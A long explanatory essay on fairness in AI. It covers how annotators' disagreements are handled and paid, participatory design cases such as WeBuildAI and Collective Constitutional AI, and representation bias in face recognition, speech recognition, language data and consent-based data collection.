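Dataset creators commonly reduce annotators' differing judgments to a single label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 48 of them settled disagreements by simple majority and nine threw out the disputed items. More than half did not report who the annotators were. A single label makes sense when some annotators have misread a fixed rule, such as a platform's written policy, but less so when the question is whether people find something offensive.

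Several datasets now keep each person's ratings together with information about the rater. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used it to model each annotator's standard of safety and to find views that a majority vote would suppress. However, demographics may explain little of the disagreement in DICES. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found only a weak link between raters' demographic traits and their ratings there, but a strong one, especially for age, in a larger dataset on toxic comments.

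The PRISM dataset links about 1,500 people in 75 countries to their conversations with language models and their ratings of the replies. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) used it to test ways of adapting a model to each user's sensitivity to toxic language. The best method differed between racial groups, and one method made the match worse for mixed-race users. An overall average would have hidden these differences. The details are uncertain because the groups differed in size and software produced the sensitivity scores. *PluriHarms* (2026), a newer dataset of judgements about harm, records a wider range of annotator traits.

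Keeping raters' disagreements in the training data may also produce a better model. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority labels. Part of this gain may come from the larger amount of training data, since the 1,761 replies had 5,475 ratings.

A cheaper approach is to ask a language model to rate content as a member of a given group would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that this shifts all of the model's ratings up or down, in a direction not reliably related to the group. The shift happened to help with politeness, where the models' ratings started too low, but it often moved their offensiveness ratings further from those of the people they were supposed to represent.

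### Pay and conditions

Data annotation is the part of the AI job market where women are best represented, and it pays far less than research jobs. Axios reports that US annotators are split roughly evenly between men and women, with median pay of $51,000, compared with $223,000 for members of technical staff. Annotators outside the US can earn much less. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

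Better pay and working conditions are possible, at least in research. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average, and hid each image until the rater chose to see it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may also change how the same person judges, which a record of raters' backgrounds would not reveal.

### What an organisation can do

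CSIRO's guidelines recommend monitoring diversity targets, adding diversity and inclusion to staff training, and hiring people from fields such as social work, public health and journalism. They also call for confidential feedback on workplace culture, channels for users to report harm, and engagement with affected communities. Before and during a project, the guidelines advise staff and outsiders to discuss why it should happen, whom it is for and who should build it.

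Most of this is sensible, but little of it is backed by experimental evidence that it makes systems fairer. Fair access to good jobs is a stronger reason for wider hiring than the prospect of a less biased product. Training deserves particular caution because most engineers in the Cowgill experiment did not follow the technical advice they received. A company that relies on training should check whether its engineers can apply it to a real dataset.

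The same experiment more strongly supports using representative data and rewarding engineers for using it well. An organisation that can afford to have several people build models separately may also gain accuracy by averaging the models' predictions, especially if the builders are not all men. For subjective labels, an organisation should recruit enough raters from each relevant group to see disagreement within and between groups, and it should keep every rating. Keeping them adds almost no expense once the raters have done the work. A developer can also release individual ratings later, as Nvidia did with HelpSteer2, a set of ratings used to train language models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that the original release gave only the average of five annotators' scores, and that an update added the individual ones.

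## Involving the people affected

Annotators and engineers work for the developer, which decides what to do with their contributions. Participatory design lets people who will be affected by a system help decide what it does. Its supporters argue that affected people know things developers don't, so the system should turn out better. They also argue that people are entitled to a say in decisions that shape their lives, whether or not the system improves. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing systems. A project respects the entitlement only if participants decided something, and in most published projects they decided very little.

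### From Scandinavian workplaces to AI

Participatory design developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions feared that computers would replace skilled workers or reduce their jobs to routine work. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes how unions and researchers set up joint projects so that workers could influence how employers introduced the technology. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, newspaper typographers tried out mock-ups of page-layout tools before anyone wrote the software. Workers taught designers how they did their jobs and learned from them what computers could do, an exchange known in participatory design as mutual learning.

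Those workers had advantages that people affected by AI usually lack. They belonged to strong unions, knew one another and could bargain with their employer. Applicants rejected by a credit model have probably never met and have nothing to bargain with. Participation in AI projects therefore depends much more on the goodwill of the people who run them.

### From being consulted to owning the system

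Delgado, Madaio and colleagues distinguish four degrees of participation in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), drawing on older scales that include Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation. The table uses the example of an imaginary city that wants software to rank applicants for social housing.

| Degree | What participants do | In the housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences | Applicants rank five criteria that officials have drawn up. |
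| Include | Discuss options that others have defined | Applicants debate the five criteria with officials. |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | Applicants and engineers draft rival scoring rules together. |
| Own | Control the process as well as the result | Applicants decide whether to have a scoring system, who designs it and when to end it. |

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Every project let people shape the user interface, for example how the system explained its outputs. Only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or decision threshold, and only eight involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I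 mean two hours". Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects.

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly due to how the sample was formed, since a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have led to a paper about an AI system.

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) found more participant ownership in a later review, *RelAItionship Building*, but they looked for a variety of projects. They studied recruitment in 37 projects and judged that ten gave at least one group of participants ownership. Researchers did the recruiting in 24 projects, and participants started it in five.

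### Whether other people can speak for them

Many teams consult stand-ins instead of the people affected. Delgado and colleagues found teachers standing in for children, actors playing patients, and technology companies' own employees speaking for their demographic groups. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a system used in public services, brought in municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups, partly because they understand how such systems affect citizens. An ombudsman may well see patterns in complaints that no single claimant could. But a survey on welfare suggests that outsiders are poor judges of what claimants want.

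The Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting longer (eight weeks, for instance) for a human administrator's decision and getting a faster decision from AI with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful rejection. Many people accepted some loss of accuracy for speed, but benefit recipients were much more reluctant than others. In Britain, many participants preferred human caseworkers even if AI was just as fast and accurate. Telling people they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly.

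The researchers also asked each group to guess how the other would answer. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated recipients' trust in AI, while recipients understood the other group better. The error persisted in the British survey even though the researchers paid a bonus for accurate guesses, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause. More likely, people who have never depended on a benefit find it hard to imagine the harm a wrongful refusal does, whereas recipients hear majority opinion all the time.

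The choices were hypothetical, and people may feel differently when a real payment is late. Still, the result shows the risk of relying on average preferences. Recipients made up about 20% of the American sample, which was representative of the population, so a simple vote there would mostly have recorded the views of people with nothing at stake.

### Running a participatory project

A team should start by listing everyone the system will score, serve or replace, and asking what happens to each of them if the system makes a mistake. The most common failure is to involve only the people who will operate it. In Kim and colleagues' review, 24 of the 37 projects recruited people who would use a system's output to make decisions, and only 14 recruited people those decisions would be about. This failure is easy to spot because the list of participants includes nobody the system could refuse anything.

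Recruiting takes longer than most teams expect. Teams most often recruited through an existing organisation, as in 22 of the 37 projects. Approaching strangers is less reliable. Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, one of whom described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits without securing any collaboration. Another said that an offer of payment from an unfamiliar institution can look like marketing, and that some communities distrust a university because of how it has treated them. Organisations can vouch for a team, but they mostly reach their own members.

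Participants also need money for more than their time. In *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), one workshop participant said that monthly meetings are sustainable only if the budget covers childcare and travel. Two signs of poor recruitment are a high dropout rate and a gap between the participants' backgrounds and those of the people affected. Outsiders often can't check for that gap. Only 17 of the 37 projects documented how they had recruited every group.

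Before the first meeting, the team should write down which decisions are still open. These might include whether to build the system, what it predicts, which data it uses, where the cut-off lies and how people can appeal. Delgado's interviewees said their organisations often allowed discussion of how to deploy AI but not of whether to deploy it. If patients advising on the hospital's health-risk algorithm had been allowed to discuss only the screen doctors see, the algorithm would still have predicted costs. If participants keep raising matters that the facilitator has to exclude, the team has probably settled the important questions too early.

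The method should suit the decisions that are open.

| Method | Best suited to | How it fails | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Finding problems the team has not thought of | The facilitator or a few confident speakers steer it. | The notes record agreement and hardly any objections. |
| Standing panel | Decisions that recur over months | Members come to think like the staff they meet. | New recruits disagree sharply with long-serving members. |
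| Voting | Many people and clear options | The organisers write all the options. | Many people abstain or ask for something not on the ballot. |
| Co-design | Working out a concrete design with its trade-offs | Designers translate the ideas into what they already planned. | The result closely resembles the team's first draft. |

A vote can also set the rule for later decisions. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) proposes a scheme for sharing out a public budget in which residents vote, before the algorithm runs, on how much weight it gives to different considerations. But a single vote records opinion at one moment. One of Delgado's interviewees, who was building a system to allocate resources, found that many people's priorities had changed considerably by the end of the exercise. They first thought of their own access, then began to consider other people's poverty.

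The participants' decisions have to bind the people who build the system. At a minimum, the team can promise in writing to follow them on the open questions, and name who may overrule them and on what grounds. Mushkani and colleagues go further, proposing community veto rights throughout a system's life. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which objected to the city's welfare-fraud model before the pilot, had no veto. When this step fails, nobody can name a feature of the finished system that the participants changed.

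Finally, the team reports back on what it changed, what it left alone and why. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may cause "participation fatigue", which a team will notice as falling attendance. A written report is also useful evidence where the law requires consultation. The team should stay in contact once the system is running, because a tool can fall out of use when its makers leave. Three of Kim's five interviewees said that the algorithms they had built for nonprofits were no longer in use. The researchers had changed universities, or the nonprofit had changed how it collected data. Some of the nonprofits still gained benefits such as funding or better records.

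### WeBuildAI: models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but might mean longer drives. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping 23 staff members, volunteers, donors and workers at recipient organisations decide how to balance fairness against driving distance. They paid participants $10 an hour.

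Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since their last donation and five other factors. From these choices, a program estimated how much weight the person gave each factor. The resulting model scores a recipient as

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈,

where each *x* is the value of a factor and each *w* is the weight that person puts on it. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand. When they compared the two without being told which was which, ten preferred the model learned from their choices and five preferred their own rule.

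For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With *m* options, the option in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points. Suppose one model ranks three pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, B gets 1 + 2 = 3 and C gets 0 + 1 = 1, so B wins.

 

Nearly all the participants thought the groups should not have equal votes. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. A dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points and makes the final choice.

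Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on the records of 1,760 past donations.

| Measure | Human dispatchers | Voted algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations between recipients (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 is the maximum) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area receiving a donation | 18.3% | 21.6% |
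| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a replay of old records, the algorithm sent food to more organisations and poorer areas without longer drives. The replay can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new routes, and the paper left field use as a next step. The paper compared the algorithm only with busy dispatchers and random choice. An algorithm that the researchers wrote alone, giving some weight to poverty and distance, might have done as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the voting caused the improvement.

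The staff learned from the process that the volunteers' models varied widely. Some gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives, which the staff had assumed mattered most to volunteers. Staff members also discovered that they disagreed with one another about whether to favour larger organisations.

The people who eat the donated food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally don't know how the donations reach them and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so workers at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers. They planned to recruit minority groups and food recipients in later work.

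### Collective Constitutional AI: a public sample writes the rules

A chatbot has too many users for its developer to interview them all. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles that guides their answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the American public to write one. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit.

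The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match on race because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. On Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, participants voted on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave. They had to cast 30 votes before adding their own statement. In all, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

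Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not meet, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

A statement that 90% of both groups support scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One with 95% support in group A and 60% in group B scores only 0.57, even if group A is so large that the statement is very popular overall. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the minimum score at about 0.72.

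They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions. The two performed equally well on language, mathematics, and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the question positively where Anthropic's model refused to answer.

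This is better evidence than the food-donation test because the researchers compared two models trained by the same method. But they compared only one public constitution with one company constitution, and a second draft by the company might also have reduced bias. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow any particular principle.

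*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers this objection, since it stops a large group from outvoting a small one that thinks differently, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. If a minority makes up 5% of each of two groups and opposes a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily.

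Anthropic did not have to follow the public's decisions in its products. It later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

### Te Hiku Media: speech tools under Māori control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe its decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, so that learners could search the archive. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud on a website. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, totaling 310 hours of speech with matching text. The first speech-recognition model trained on them was 86% accurate.

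The community's own institution chose the problem, gathered the data and built the tool, then released the data only under a licence meant to keep control with Māori. This is ownership in Delgado's sense, although the people who read the phrases did not each vote on the design but trusted a broadcaster that answers to local tribes. The accuracy figure shows that such an organisation can build a working system, but not that an outside developer would have built a worse one. The response is perhaps more informative, because people are unlikely to give that much time to a project they distrust.

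Elmqvist and colleagues cite a 2020 project on machine translation for more than 30 African languages, in which people without formal training contributed to the research. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes Turkopticon, a tool that lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rate the people who hire them.

### Objections, and what participation has changed

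Critics describe many projects as "participation-washing", a term Mona Sloane and colleagues use for consultation that serves the designers at the participants' expense and makes it look as if participants consented to decisions already made. Delgado's figures support this criticism, at least as a description of common practice. Some of Delgado's interviewees said that limited participation is better than none, but Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token exercise can harm participants or replace a more serious one.

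Participants' satisfaction is not enough to judge a participatory process by. Everyone in the food-donation study said the process improved their trust in the algorithm and the nonprofit. That is welcome if the trust is deserved, but a company could use the same effect to make an unfair system more acceptable. A safer test is whether participants ever got something the organisation had not wanted to give.

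A related complaint is that participation is often unpaid labour, since companies gain data and advice they would otherwise have to buy. Paying participants partly addresses this, though $10 an hour is low. Control over the result also matters, and volunteers who improve a company's product have no claim on it. By contrast, Te Hiku's contributors gave their recordings to an institution of their own, and Kim and colleagues describe a campaign in which workers pooled data to investigate how algorithms set their wages.

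Volunteers also tend to be unrepresentative, because taking part requires free time and some confidence. Organisers can use quotas or random selection, but a sample that mirrors the whole population will contain few of the people most affected, as the welfare survey shows. It is better to recruit heavily from the affected groups and report their views separately. One of Kim's interviewees had left out a group because reaching it might have added years to the project. In hindsight, the interviewee thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

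Involving the people affected is harder for general-purpose models, because that group cannot be defined. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community process can overcome the cost and scale of training the largest models, and concentrate on systems that others build on top of them. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes assembling general-purpose systems from parts that many people contribute, but its researchers assembled and ran the test systems themselves and say they did not implement collective governance. The problem is smaller once someone puts a model to a particular use, since a hospital that adopts a chatbot, for example, knows who its patients are.

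Some further evidence suggests that participation changes what a system produces. For *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), 30 community organisations in Montréal helped create 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces, which Mushkani used to adjust an image generator. When residents compared the adjusted model's images with the original's, they preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgements, the original in 300 and neither in 1,100. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a sign that people need to discuss what they want, rather than as noise to remove. They may also mean that two years of work made little visible difference to most of the images.

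## Collecting the data

Suppose a company tests a system on 1,000 people. The error rate is 5% for 900 of them and 35% for the other 100, so the overall rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%.

The company can truthfully advertise an error rate of 8%, but the rate is 35% for the smaller group and 5% for the larger one. The smaller group makes up a tenth of the sample but accounts for 35 of the 80 errors.

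A team judged on the overall error rate has little reason to help the smaller group first, because halving the larger group's error rate would lower the total to 5.75%, while halving the smaller group's would lower it only to 6.25%. Training also favours the larger group, because it minimises average error across all the records. If the smaller group made up 2% of the test cases, the overall rate would be 5.6% and the company might never notice the problem.

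Representation bias is a shortage of some kinds of people in the data. It leaves the model with fewer examples of them to learn from, and the test with too few to reveal how poorly the model performs on them. It often arises because researchers gather the data that is easiest to get. As Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) explain in *Gender Shades*, many face datasets begin with software that searches the web for pictures containing faces, so people whose faces the software misses are left out. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs that was long the standard test for face recognition, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% White.

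### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify faces as male or female. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built a new one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and skin tones differ widely between the African and Nordic countries. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. They used skin type instead of race because racial categories vary by country and each covers many skin tones.

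The services had these error rates in spring 2017:

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the faces but accounted for at least 61% of each service's errors. Image quality might have explained this, since the European pictures tended to be sharper, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were consistent and skin types varied. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other errors. Limited training data was not proven to be the cause, because none of the companies disclosed what data it had used.

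All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos, did much worse, with error rates for darker women of 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that bad publicity pushed the named companies to act, but they also knew which photographs the researchers would use, so some of the improvement may not have carried over to other faces. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering gender classification, which also removed the problem of sorting everyone into two sexes by appearance.

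### Face recognition today

Face recognition decides whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from gender classification. A recognition system can miss a true match or report a false one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, measures both errors in algorithms that developers submit voluntarily.

Leading face recognition algorithms are now very accurate, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), but their error rates generally differ between demographic groups. False match rates vary much more than miss rates do. False matches are more common for women, for African and Asian faces, and for old and very young people, although some algorithms are exceptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analysed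 NIST's results from March 2025 and found that, among the ten most accurate algorithms, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

These ratios might not matter if false matches were rare enough, and when someone unlocks a phone they usually are. A search through a large database is different. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation by the scientist who explains NIST's face tests, sets out the arithmetic. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, and the system compares a photograph with *N* other people independently, the probability of at least one false match is

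1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ,

which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. In NIST's made-up example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men, and zero between a woman and a man. A woman who is not in the database then has an 18% chance of matching someone who is, while a man's chance is 0.8%. Women are a minority of the database and still get most of the false matches.

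The gap in false match rates between groups depends heavily on the algorithm. In one NIST example, an algorithm falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. With another, every group's false match rate was within three times that of Eastern European women. The database in this test held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains some, but far from all, of the first gap.

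Training data is probably part of the cause. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, as one would expect if developers train on the faces they have most of. NIST also blames developers for not training their algorithms to equalise false matches.

The size of the racial gap in everyday use is uncertain. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that its gap is about 1.5-fold in practice, but this is the vendor's own account. NIST's figures come from good photographs, while police often search with blurred images from security cameras. By March 2026, there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches. Most of those arrested were Black, and careless police work contributed to many of the arrests.

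### Speech and dialect

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate. They count the words that the software substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) or inserted (*I*), and divide by the number of words the person actually said (*N*):

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Transcripts had more than half their words wrong for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

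The Black and white speakers came from different parts of the country, so the recordings differed in more than race. However, the gap was just as large when the researchers compared people saying identical phrases. The gap therefore probably came from the part of the software that interprets sounds, rather than from unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary. The researchers suggested that the training data included too little African American speech.

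All five systems are now out of date, so these figures do not describe current products. Speech software also covers many more languages now. Meta released a system in 2025 that covers more than 1,600, with a character error rate below 10% in 78% of them. But a system that covers a language may still recognize some of its dialects poorly, so developers have to test dialects separately. Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, have collected about 600 hours of African American English to improve recognition. Howard owns the recordings and decides who else may use them.

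### Which languages and whose writing

People speak about 7,000 languages, but language models learn mostly from the web, where a few languages dominate. When Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, it reported that a little over 5% of the training data was high-quality text in more than 30 languages other than English.

The effect on performance has shrunk but not disappeared. OpenAI tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, on a multiple-choice exam professionally translated into 14 languages. GPT-5 answered about 91% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5. Such exams also test understanding more than fluent writing, and most of the world's languages don't have one.

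Speakers of some languages also pay more for the same service. Models split text into short pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

Within English, the filters that developers use to clean web text can remove some groups' writing more than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used collection that Google built by discarding, among other things, every page that contained any word on a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. The researchers estimated that this rule removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of pages in White-aligned English.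 It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, many of which were neither offensive nor sexual. Only about 31% of the discarded pages they sampled were mainly sexual.

More sophisticated filters can have a similar effect. Some developers train a model to recognise "high-quality" writing and keep the pages it scores highly. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) applied such a filter to American school newspapers and found that it favoured those from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas. Developers have good reasons to filter, since unfiltered web text contains a lot of spam and pornography, but they can reduce the damage by checking a sample of what they discard, as Dodge and colleagues did. Most leading companies don't publish their filters, so outsiders cannot tell how much text such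 filtering removes from the training data of current models.

### When more data does not close the gap

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) explain in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that a group's error rate has three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available information. Bias, in this statistical sense, is error from using a kind of model that cannot fit the group's pattern. Variance is error from learning on a limited sample, and it is the only part that more records of the same kind will reduce. Suppose the 35% error rate in the opening example consists of 10 points of noise, 5 of bias and 20 of variance. Unlimited data of the same kind would still leave the smaller group with an error rate of 15%.

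A team can check whether more data would help before paying for it. It trains the model on a tenth of the smaller group's records, then on a fifth, and so on, and plots the group's error each time. If the error is still falling at the end, more records will probably help. If it has flattened, the team needs better information about each person or a different model. None of this helps when the labels are wrong, as they were for the hospital's hiring model.

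In face recognition, it is hard even to define balanced data. The Federation of American Scientists describes BUPT-Balancedface, a dataset with equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame, a difference that could affect a model. The categories are also debatable, since "Asian" groups Chinese and Japanese people together and no category fits people of mixed race. In some experiments, balanced data did not produce equal performance across groups, and occasionally a less balanced dataset gave fairer and more accurate results. Differences in hairstyles, beards and lighting may explain some of the remaining performance gaps.

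Several companies have greatly reduced the gaps in their algorithms within two or three years of their first NIST test, while others have made no relative progress. A developer that has not tried to reduce the gap therefore has little basis for claiming it is unavoidable.

### The costs of being included

Filling a gap in a dataset requires collecting data from the people it leaves out, and companies have sometimes done this badly. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset assembled to make face recognition fairer. NBC News reported that the dataset's nearly one million pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and that the people in them had not agreed to this use. Later that year the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them $5 gift cards.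 Some of the workers said their managers had told them to hide that they were recording faces.

Including a group in the data can also make its members easier to monitor. The Chinese government has used face recognition widely to monitor Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and greater accuracy would make that monitoring more effective. In 2017 the programmer Nabil Hassein made a similar argument about American policing, saying that he did not want Black people included in a technology that police would use against them. But inaccurate face recognition has also led police to arrest the wrong people. Whether monitoring or misidentification is the greater risk depends on how the system is used, and someone who objects to that use has no reason to help improve the data.

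Sony has shown with its FHIBE dataset that a company can collect diverse images with consent. *Fair Human-Centric Image Dataset for Ethical AI Benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset. FHIBE differs in most respects from a collection such as MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft scraped from the web and withdrew in 2019.

| | FHIBE | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,318 | About 10 million |
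| People | 1,981, from 81 countries and territories | About 100,000, mostly public figures |
| Consent | People agreed, received payment and can withdraw | Microsoft did not ask |
| Personal traits | People described themselves | Others have to guess |
| Main purpose | Testing for bias | Training |

Because participants described themselves in detail, researchers can use FHIBE to help explain gaps in accuracy as well as measure them. Some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and the researchers traced this partly to greater variety in their hairstyles. But FHIBE has only about a thousandth as many images as MS-Celeb-1M, far too few to train a modern face recognition system. It is therefore a better way to test models, but developers may still have trained those models on scraped pictures. Withdrawal also has limits, because Sony can delete its own copy of a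 photograph more easily than copies held by others. Microsoft had this problem when copies of MS-Celeb-1M kept circulating.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Individual consent does not cover every interest people have in data about them. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to university researchers, believing they were for a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. Such findings affect every member, including those who never gave blood. The university settled the tribe's claims in 2010 for $700,000 and returned the samples.

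Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their members, lands and cultures. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and advocates, set out four principles for it in 2019, known by the initials CARE:

- **Collective benefit:** the community gains from the use of its data.
- **Authority to control:** the community decides who may use the data and how.
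- **Responsibility:** those who use the data show how they support the community.
- **Ethics:** the community's own values determine what counts as a harm or a benefit.

CARE was a response to the open-data movement, whose FAIR principles state that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Open data is most useful to those with the most computing power, who are seldom the people who supplied the data.

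Te Hiku Media's licence for its Māori recordings puts the CARE principles into practice, but a licence protects only material that a community has not already put online. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of te reo Māori audio from the web, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Te Hiku objected that outsiders would profit from a language that earlier governments had tried to suppress. A speaker who wants a working transcription tool may welcome Whisper, and the CARE principles do not specify who speaks for a community when its members disagree.

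### Recording race, sex or disability

An organisation cannot compare error rates for disabled and non-disabled people unless it knows who is disabled. But once it has that information, it could misuse the data, lose them to hackers or be forced to hand them over. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army round them up for internment. People who remember such episodes have reason not to disclose personal information, and if the most vulnerable people withhold it most often, the organisation's figures will understate the problem.

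Researchers often use a substitute to avoid asking people for demographic details. NIST uses country of birth in place of ethnicity, and chose countries with little recent migration from other continents so that the substitute would work better. US regulators have estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. These methods are less intrusive, but they put some people in the wrong group, which can hide a real gap between groups or distort its size. They work poorly for disability, which a name or a photograph seldom reveals. A safer way to get accurate answers is to ask a smaller group of paid volunteers and use their data only for testing, as Sony did, but the volunteers may not resemble the people who apply for a loan or a job.

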